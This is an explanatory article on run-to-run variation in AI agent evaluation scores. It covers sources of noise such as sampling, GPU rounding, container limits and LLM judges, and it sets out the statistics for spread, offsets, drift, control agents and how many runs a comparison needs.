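# How much an AI agent's evaluation score moves when nothing has changed: repeated runs, first-run offsets and control agents

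## What an agent's score measures and the ways it can move

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called the harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and determines when the work ends. Evaluators test an agent by giving it a fixed set of tasks and calculating the percentage it completes successfully. Developers use this score to choose between models, and safety teams use it to decide whether a system is fit to release.

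When evaluators run the same agent on the same tasks again, the score usually changes. The change may be a few points of random variation. It may also come from a difference that day in the machine, the grader or the model provider, in which case it can look exactly like progress or decline in the agent. To attribute a change in score to a new version of an agent, evaluators have to know how much the score moves when the agent stays the same.

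### An agent with forty tasks

Suppose a company's engineers test a bug-fixing agent on 40 old software bugs. That is a realistic number, since Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks. For each task, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, reads files, makes edits and tries them out. A trajectory is the record of everything the model and its environment produce during one attempt. A grader, here a set of automated tests, then marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. A run is one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, and it produces one score. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so a run with 26 passes scores 65.

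The instrument is everything used to turn the agent's work into a score: the tasks, the machines, the grader, the logging and the harness settings that engineers choose, such as time limits. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ways each part can vary, including ambiguous task wording, limits on how often a program may call an outside service, and loose matching of answers.

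Now suppose that the agent always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 8, and solves each of the other 12 half the time. The number of tasks it solves in a run is then 20 plus the number of heads in 12 coin tosses. The expected score is 65, but a run can score anywhere from 50 to 80. Two runs get the same score only about 16 percent of the time, and they differ by at least 7.5 points roughly 30 percent of the time. Real agents can show a similar mixture. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one unchanged agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

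A run's score is therefore one draw from a distribution, and the engineers want to know the distribution's mean. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean, describes how far single draws typically fall from it. For 12 fair coins it is 1.73 heads, or 4.3 points here. The run-to-run spread is this standard deviation over repeated runs of an unchanged agent on an unchanged instrument.

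The spread depends on more than the average score. A second agent that solves each of the 40 tasks with probability 0.65 also has an expected score of 65, but its spread is 7.5 points. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the spread for one agent on one task set applies to another agent or task set.

### The score equation

With several agents, evaluators often work in rounds, and each agent makes one run per round. The score *y* of agent *i* in round *t* is then a sum of four parts:

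*y*ᵢₜ = *μ*ᵢ + *r*ₜ + *d*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *μ*ᵢ is the agent's level, its expected score under normal conditions. The term *r*ₜ is an effect that all agents share in that round, *d*ᵢₜ is an effect specific to this agent in that round, and *ε*ᵢₜ is random error, which averages to zero over many runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, split the score on a single question into a mean and a zero-mean random part. The equation applies the same split to whole runs and adds the shared effect *r*ₜ and the agent-specific effect *d*ᵢₜ.

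The bug-fixing agent has a level of 65. In the third round, someone updates the grader, which now rejects a valid style of repair, and this lowers every agent's score by 5 points. On the same day, the company that hosts this agent's model starts serving a slightly different build, which lowers the agent's score by another 2.5. The agent also happens to win seven coin tosses instead of six, which adds 2.5. The engineers see a score of 60 and can't tell from it which of the four parts moved.

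Repeating runs under the same conditions averages out the random error but does not change *r* or *d*. To detect a shared effect, the engineers need a second agent in the same round. A control agent is one that they deliberately leave unchanged and re-evaluate alongside the changed ones. If a new version and the control both fall by 5 points, a shared effect becomes the more likely explanation. If only the new version falls, the cause could be the new code, an effect particular to that agent, or chance.

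*CausalOdyssey* (2026) is a system of several language-model agents that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. Its developers re-ran it on 624 patients, removing one component at a time. These components start work only after the ranking is complete, so removing them could not affect it, and the reruns served as a largely unintended control. The share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still differed by 1 to 2.5 points, because each rerun called the ranking model again. A reader who did not know when the components ran would have attributed the differences to them.

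*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on making programs run faster, and its results show how the equation applies to real scores. The last row and the discussion below it use simple averages of the published figures.

| Model behind the agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.61 | 32.74 | 40.18 | 35.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.87 | 29.27 | 32.07 | 29.74 |
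| Grok 4.6 | 27.53 | 26.03 | 24.93 | 26.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.42 | 22.24 | 29.07 | 25.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.23 | 20.07 | 22.84 | 20.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.47 | 19.78 | 21.70 | 20.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.29 | 19.92 | 14.22 | 17.81 |
| Hy3 | 11.16 | 12.05 | 12.17 | 11.80 |
| All eight | 23.07 | 22.76 | 24.65 | 23.49 |

The right-hand column estimates each agent's level. The bottom row hints at a shared effect, since the third round averaged 1.7 points more than the first two. But the individual changes run from a rise of 6.5 points to a fall of 5.4, which is too wide a scatter to establish one. GLM-5.2 has a mean of 17.81, and the third round stood 1.15 above the overall average, so the two together predict about 19.0. It scored 14.22. The missing 4.7 points belong to *d* or *ε*, and with one run per round there is no way to divide them. (The rounds are also only rough sessions: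 they group the first, second and third attempts at each task by completion time.)

### Spread, offset and drift

The invented agent makes eight runs, and the scores could come out in any of these ways:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 65 | 70 | 62.5 | 60 | 67.5 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| Offset in the first run | 77.5 | 65 | 62.5 | 70 | 60 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
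| Drift | 70 | 67.5 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 62.5 | 60 |

Random error alone can produce the top row. The scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 4.0, close to the 4.3 expected from the coin tosses.

In the middle row, runs 2 to 8 average 65 and the first run scores 12.5 points higher. An offset is a constant difference like this between one run, or one group of runs, and the others. In the equation, this offset is a value of *r* or *d* that is present in the first run and absent afterwards. Chance could produce the same gap, but only if the agent won at least 11 of its 12 coin tosses, which happens in about three runs out of a thousand. If the engineers look for a cause and find none, the difference is called an unexplained offset.

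Drift, in the bottom row, is movement of the expected score over time when nobody has deliberately changed the agent. In the equation, it appears as a slow change in *r* if the instrument is changing, or in *d* if the agent's own model is. A sudden, lasting step also counts as drift and leaves an offset between the runs before and after it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that repeating runs cannot remove the drift caused by model providers' updates.

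The top and bottom rows contain the same eight numbers in different orders, so their means and standard deviations are identical. In the top row, the order of the runs carries no information. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable. Ignoring ties, each of eight exchangeable runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the first is the highest one time in eight. Runs with drift or a first-run offset are not exchangeable, and a test for either has to use the order of the runs.

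Six of the eight agents in the *Accelerate Bench* table had their best score in the third round. If the rounds were exchangeable and the agents' scores varied independently, six or more agents would share a best round about 6 percent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but well short of proof.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. For an average of several runs, it describes how far the average is likely to fall from the expected score. If the *m* runs are independent, it equals the spread of single runs divided by the square root of *m*. Eight runs with a standard deviation of 4.0 give a standard error of 1.4, so the engineers could report the top row as 65, give or take 1.4. The same calculation also gives 1.4 for the drifting row, but that figure is misleading because those eight runs don't share a single expected score.

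In practice, researchers have to take it partly on trust that the agent and the instrument are unchanged. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their coding agents and the names of their models, but they accept that their measured variation includes whatever changed during the runs, because the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. A spread in scores from hosted models may therefore include a little undetected drift.

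### The same tasks again, or new tasks of the same kind

An error bar on an agent's score can show how much the score might vary if the agent repeated the same 40 tasks, or how much it might vary on 40 other tasks of the same kind. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the given items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar items.

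In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Both models are deterministic, so repeating the evaluation would reproduce the scores exactly. But on a fresh set of 100 questions each score could easily move by 5, so the lead of 2 is almost no evidence of which model is better in general.

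For an agent whose attempts succeed or fail independently, the squared standard error of an average over *n* tasks and *m* runs is *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*). *B* is the variance in success rate between tasks, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty. *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Only the second term applies when the agent is rerun on the same tasks, while both apply when the score is used to estimate performance on other tasks of the same kind.

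For the bug-fixing agent, *B* is 0.1525 and *W* is 0.075. A single run has a standard error of 4.3 points for the same 40 tasks and 7.5 points for new ones. Ten runs reduce the standard error to 1.4 points for the same tasks but only to 6.3 for new ones, and no number of runs brings it below 6.2 for new tasks. If the engineers used those 400 attempts to try 400 different tasks once each, the standard error for new tasks would drop to 2.4 points. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise using all the available tasks before repeating any when the claim is about general ability.

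Whether an unchanged agent's score has moved is a question of the first type, because the tasks stay the same and their difficulty cancels out. The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the task results divided by the square root of the number of tasks, is 7.5 points for this agent. NIST notes that such intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, and an engineer who relied on them here would dismiss real shifts as noise. Wang criticises the paper behind Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for the opposite mistake of reporting confidence intervals that reflect only repeated runs.

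The figure of 4.3 assumes that the 12 uncertain tasks succeed or fail independently. An overloaded server can break this assumption by making many attempts time out in the same run, and whole-run scores then vary more than the task-by-task calculation predicts. Only complete runs repeated on separate occasions can reveal this extra variation.

### Baselines that rest on one run

A baseline is the unchanged agent's score, which evaluators compare with later scores. Very often it comes from a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run an agent once per task, and warn that a rise from 31 to 33 percent may be due to chance alone.

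An unlucky baseline is worse than an unlucky later run, because its error enters every comparison that follows. The invented agent scores 57.5 or less in about one run out of 14. If that run becomes the baseline, each later version seems to gain 7.5 points or more without any improvement. Jarmak describes a real case from a tool that builds coding tasks out of a repository's history. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and much of that lead came from a single task, where the gap was 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero. The apparent gain came from one unusually low baseline score.

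In safety testing, random sampling can change even the verdict, including for language models without tools. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which examines how consistently such models refuse harmful requests, reports that evaluators misclassify 7.6 percent of prompts when they use a single response per prompt. Two evaluators who use different random seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

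For some safety claims, the mean is the wrong measure. An agent that takes a harmful action in one out of ten attempts at a task has a 90 percent chance of passing a single test and a 59 percent chance of passing five in a row. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave each model five attempts at each of 110 tasks. On most tasks, every model except GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at least one of the five attempts.

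An agent's overall score can be steadier than its scores in individual categories. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which measures how often attacks on an agent succeed, repeated 60 of its cases twice after the original run and found a fairly stable overall success rate. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks changed by at most one. But each category had only about two cases, so one case can move a category's rate by 50 percentage points. The repeats are therefore much better evidence for the overall rate than for any comparison between categories.

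## Why identical runs give different scores

The agent from the previous section fixes each of 12 bugs half the time. When engineers start two attempts at one of these bugs with the same bug report, code and model, one can pass while the other fails. The model, the computer on which the agent works, and the grader can each cause the difference.

### The prompt and the first tokens

The prompt can differ between runs even when nobody has edited it. Harnesses add details such as the operating system and the working directory, and error messages later repeat the directory's name. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt left the choice open. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under an account named "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, so the evaluators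 could not tell whether the path had influenced the choice. They also gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows, and several of them picked a different programming platform on each system. Microsoft gives no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

When the prompts match exactly, the model is the next source of variation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token *i* it computes a number *z*ᵢ, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

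*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Lowering the temperature, *T*, makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

At temperatures above 0, random sampling soon makes two attempts at the same task diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. The median was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that they ran in a simple harness called nano-agent.

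### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should in principle produce the same text every time. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, it only delayed the point where runs diverged, from a median of token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. It did not reduce the run-to-run spread in scores for any of the six agents they tested, and in nano-agent it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

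The remaining variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model's token probabilities come from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes them slightly.

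Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), whose scheduling can alter the order of the additions. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, argues that the main cause is instead changes in batch size. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time, and a language model generating text normally uses no operations that depend on which thread finishes first. But a server processes requests from several users together, and its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an outside evaluator can neither see nor control.

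He tested this by asking one model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on that server. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. Evaluators who run an open model themselves can accept the slowdown, but those who use a hosted model depend on what the provider installs.

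Hardware and batch size can also change scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation with the 16-bit format was 1.04 points.

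Outputs start to differ where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one setup, but on another, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer and often have such near-ties, so tiny rounding differences have many chances to change a word.

### From a different word to a different result

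Once two runs differ by one token, the model computes every later token from different text. Bjarnason and colleagues show this in a task from Django, a Python web framework, where the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent then searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and found the right place.

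The example shows how a small difference can grow, but one pair of runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure. Most splits don't change the result, even though trajectories nearly always separate early. The agent in *AgentLens* got the same result in all five runs on half of its scenarios. An early split changes the score only if the agent could plausibly pass or fail the task, as with the 12 uncertain bugs.

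On such tasks, the effect can be very large. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business web applications and restores the applications to the same state before each run. One model's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. On a task about reimbursing expenses, another model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in a later one. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the differences to random choices at decision points, such as which application to open first. Restoring the state rules out effects left over from earlier runs, but page load times may still differ between runs.

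### The computer on which the agent works

Such timing differences are a separate source of variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested a way of giving feedback to web-programming agents on 50 projects of about 20 tasks each. Two of its configurations used the same model at temperature 0 and differed only in the feedback the agent received after a failed first attempt. Their first attempts should therefore have given the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks passed under one configuration and failed under the other, and 27 of the 50 projects had different scores.

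Several causes of the differences appeared in the logs. Sometimes the agent contacted a web server before the server had finished starting, got an error and began to fix a problem that did not exist. Some commands exceeded a 60-second limit in one run and finished in time in the other. The computer also listed files in varying order, so the agent edited different files first.

This comparison is imperfect because a project ends as soon as the agent fails the same task twice, so feedback that rescues one task also gives the agent a first attempt at later tasks it would not have reached. The projects for which the developers had switched feedback off are a better control, and their results differed just as strikingly between runs. On a project using the Next.js framework, the agent completed 10 tasks in one run and none in the other. *WatchPoint* attributes the variation to tool use rather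 than the model, but the model ran on a hosted service, so changes in batch size may have contributed.

The stopping rule also makes results within a project depend on each other, since one early failure can make the agent lose every later task. This dependence widens the spread of whole-run scores, as an overloaded server does.

Environment errors do not affect all agents equally. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, notes that some methods make more model calls than others and so have more opportunities to run into a slow page or a failing server. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck on a comparison between two such methods, but the method that makes more calls is still at a disadvantage.

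### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much the computer an agent runs on can change its score. When Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks mentioned earlier, their results did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

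The cause was how the engineers applied the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances. Each attempt ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. The software that manages containers has two settings, a guaranteed allocation and a limit above which it shuts the container down. The engineers had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated such spikes.

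They then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8 percent at 1x to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended amount (3x) and 0.5 percent without a limit. The success rate did not change significantly between 1x and 3x (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. It began to climb above 3x, and without a limit it was 6 points higher than at 1x (p < 0.01).

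The two ranges need different explanations. From 3x to no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error became a success, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from attempts that had not crashed before. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run demanding tests, which made the benchmark easier.

Raising a container's memory limit can make a task easier for some agents but not others. One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need very little memory, so a higher limit doesn't help them.

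The engineers found that the effect went in the same direction in other Anthropic models, but its size differed. They also varied memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, with 10 attempts at each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory than with the basic amount.

Scores may have changed between 1x and 3x even though no significant change was found. Anthropic puts the spread across the moderate settings at just under 2 points, and advises readers to distrust leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. It also recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the shutdown limit separately, with a gap large enough to prevent needless crashes but small enough that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise.

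Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with ample resources and chose limits that did not affect the results, including a uniform 8-hour time limit. They also removed 8 tasks and repaired 19, in some cases because the instructions or the grading were unreliable. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its length limit. The developers say this reduces measurement noise, but they don't report the run-to-run spread before and after. A change to resources now requires a new main version number, so users know they have to rerun their agents before comparing scores.

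### Time of day

Anthropic also mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The engineers had not measured this effect.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly patterns in the scores of a model without tools. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no long-term trend. Daily and weekly rhythms together accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in the three-hourly averages and could move the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

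This evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. The analysis tested almost 90 frequencies at a 5 percent threshold each, so about four would pass by chance, and Tschisgale and Wulff found six peaks. The peaks do lie roughly at the frequencies expected from a daily rhythm that varies over the week. But the study covers only one problem and one older model, and it does not establish a cause. A time-of-day effect is plausible for agents, because slow responses can push an attempt past its time limit, but its size is unknown.

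### The grader

Grading with an ordinary program may add almost no variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied agents that improved a program for predicting flight delays. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Retraining a finished program from scratch reproduced its score to within about 0.0002. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.0107, about 50 times as much, so nearly all of the variation came from the agents' work.

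Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and it can grade the same trajectory differently each time. Evaluators can measure this variation by regrading saved trajectories. The agent's work is then fixed, so any change in the score comes from the judge.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, did this for a benchmark of 258 tasks in which agents use images and software tools to help a user. A language model plays the user, and another judges whether the agent met five criteria, all of which it must satisfy to pass. The researchers repeated the whole evaluation three times for two agents, and separately ran the judge three times on fixed trajectories:

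| Agent's model | Standard deviation, full runs | Standard deviation, judge only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

If the judge's errors are independent of the agent's variation, their variances add up, so subtracting the judge's variance from the total gives the agent's share. For GPT-5.4 that is 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of 0.75 points. This remainder also includes variation from the simulated user, who may phrase requests differently each time. On these figures, the judge produced more than half of the variance. Grading each trajectory three times and averaging the grades would reduce the total standard deviation from 1.21 to about 0.93 without any new agent runs.

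For KIMI 2.6, the judge alone appeared to vary more than the judge and agent together, so the same subtraction gives an impossible negative variance. This is probably because three runs are too few. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs is about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The *MM-ToolSandBox* figures are good evidence that judge noise can be as large as agent noise, but they don't give a reliable ratio between the two.

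Replacing the judge changes scores in a way that repeated runs of the new judge would not undo. When Ma and colleagues graded the trajectories of ten agents with Gemini 3.0 Flash instead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, every agent's score rose, by 1.1 to 8.9 points (4.2 on average). In the score equation, the average increase is a shared effect *r*, and each agent's deviation from it is an agent-specific effect *d*.

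### Which causes average out

Whether repeated runs remove a source of variation depends on how often that source changes. The table sorts the causes by how much of an evaluation each one affects at once. The symbols come from the score equation, and *ε* is random error.

| Cause | What it affects at once | Term | Do repeated runs average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | One attempt | *ε* | Yes |
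| Rounding that varies with server load | One attempt, if the load keeps changing | *ε* | Yes |
| Late server starts, file order, isolated timeouts | One attempt, or a chain of linked tasks | *ε* | Yes |
| Random variation in a judge's verdicts | One verdict | *ε* | Yes |
| Slow or overloaded model service | Many attempts in the same run | *r* if all agents use the service, otherwise *d* | Only if the runs take place at different times |
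| New GPU type or number format behind one model | Every attempt by that agent | *d* | No |
| New resource limits, operating system or file paths | All agents, by different amounts | *r* and *d* | No |
| New judge model | All agents, by different amounts | *r* and *d* | No |

The last three rows concern changes between runs. A tight memory limit that stays constant lowers some agents' scores, but it does not make those scores vary from one run to the next.

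A control agent's score may not reveal a change that affects some agents more than others. If engineers halve the memory limit, a control that needs little memory will score the same as before, while a new version that installs large packages may fall by several points. The engineers would then blame the new version's code for a drop caused by the lower memory limit.

The timing of the runs can also affect whether a cause averages out. Suppose each day's conditions shift all of that day's scores by an amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, on top of the bug-fixing agent's own spread of 4.3. If the engineers make ten runs on one day, all ten share the same shift, and the standard error of their average is √(2² + 4.3²/10) = 2.4 points. If they make one run on each of ten days, the standard error is √((2² + 4.3²)/10) = 1.5 points. Anthropic accordingly recommends running public coding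 evaluations at several times and on several days. If the engineers make the first run on a busy afternoon and the other nine overnight, the afternoon's conditions appear in the results as a first-run offset.

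## Measuring the spread of an unchanged agent

The run-to-run spread is simple to calculate from the scores of repeated runs, but it is harder to keep those runs alike and to know how far to trust a standard deviation based on only a few of them.

### Setting up the repeated runs

The engineers first fix the exact model version, the harness, the prompt, the temperature, the time and memory limits, the task files and the grader. They let token sampling vary because its randomness is part of what they want to measure. Every run starts from a clean copy of the environment, so nothing carries over from the previous run.

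Researchers also record the settings for their runs, including the ones they left at their defaults. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run its own container with the same processor and memory allowance. Each of their machines ran every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine could not put one combination at a disadvantage. They set no reasoning level, so the hosting service applied its default. Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing each score with an "evaluation card" that lists the benchmark version, the model's settings, the number of runs and the scoring rules.

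Engineers have to score the same finished agent repeatedly to measure the spread of an unchanged agent. Some developers let a language model write an agent's prompt or tools, and each new round of writing produces a different agent. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured the variation between scores of one agent separately from the variation between agents built by the same method. They ran seven methods that build agents this way many times and scored each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. Repeated scores of the same agent had standard deviations between 1.0 and 4.5 points, depending on the benchmark and model. When one method built several agents in separate attempts, the standard deviation between those agents' average scores reached 12.3 points. A team that rebuilds its agent before every run measures both kinds of variation together and overstates the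 spread of an unchanged agent.

Some attempts fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure that runs each task five times, then discards attempts in which the account ran out of credit, the isolated machine failed or the agent made no tool calls. The last criterion is risky because an agent that gives up also makes no tool calls. Mustahsan and colleagues instead count timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, because users would experience them as failures. Either rule can work if a team applies it consistently. A team that counts crashes as failures in its normal reports, but discards them when it measures the spread, will underestimate how much its reported scores move.

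For every run, the engineers keep the start time, the trajectories and the result of each task, as well as the total score. The start times give the order of the runs, which they need to test for a first-run offset, and most of the calculations below use the task results. The trajectories help them interpret scores that agree closely. Jarmak describes repeated runs whose scores barely differed because the grader gave the same score to different trajectories. This agreement was evidence that the grader was stable, but the agent's behaviour could still vary.

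With *m* scores *y*₁ to *y*ₘ and their average *ȳ*, the estimated spread is

*s* = √[Σ(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*)² / (*m* − 1)]

Dividing by *m* − 1 instead of *m* corrects for the scores lying closer to their own average than to the agent's true level.

### How uncertain a standard deviation is

Suppose the engineers measure a spread of 4.0 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true spread depends on the number of runs as follows:

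| Runs | Interval for the true spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 to 128 |
| 4 | 2.3 to 14.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 to 5.8 |
| 52 | 3.4 to 5.0 |

Two runs put practically no upper limit on the true spread of an agent's scores, beyond the maximum of 50 points for any percentage score. With four runs, the highest plausible spread is still more than six times the lowest, and with ten it is more than twice the lowest.

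Standard deviations estimated from a few runs can be misleading. In the *Accelerate Bench* table, eight agents had three runs each, and their standard deviations ranged from 0.55 points for Hy3 to 3.87 for Hy4-Preview. This gap is weak evidence that Hy3 is more consistent, because if all eight agents had the same true spread, the largest estimate would still be at least seven times the smallest about one time in three.

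When several agents probably have similar spreads, the engineers can average their variances. For *Accelerate Bench*, this gives a common spread of 2.4 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 3.7, which is much narrower than the interval from three runs of one agent. But the agents' average scores range from 12 to 36, so it is doubtful that they share a common spread. Averaging is safer for successive versions of one agent.

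### Ten runs each of twelve configurations

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features, at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the average score and the run-to-run spread, both in points, at each model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0.

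| Model | Harness | Average, recommended | Spread, recommended | Average, temperature 0 | Spread, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 1.6 |
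| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 1.7 |

The spreads range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Part of that variation is due to chance, because among 12 sets of ten runs with the same true spread, the largest estimate would typically be about twice the smallest.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. This range is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 1.1 standard deviations with two runs and 3.1 with ten. Readers can therefore compare ranges only between studies with the same number of runs, but they can compare standard deviations even when the number of runs differs.

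### How many runs a comparison needs

Once the engineers know the spread *σ*, they can work out how many runs they need to detect a difference of *δ* points between two agents. If they run each agent *n* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). At the usual 5 percent significance level, they call a difference real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push half of all measured differences below the threshold. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *δ* equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

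*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

With *σ* = 1.5 and *δ* = 2, this is 15.68 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number, and a 1-point gain needs 36. Bjarnason and colleagues used the formula to calculate the number of runs per agent for the smallest, median and largest spreads they had measured:

| True difference | Spread 0.7 | Spread 1.5 | Spread 1.8 |
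|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers apply to a benchmark with 500 tasks. The bug-fixing agent is tested on only 40 tasks and its score has a spread of 4.3 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would take 74 runs of each version, and detecting a 5-point gain would take 12.

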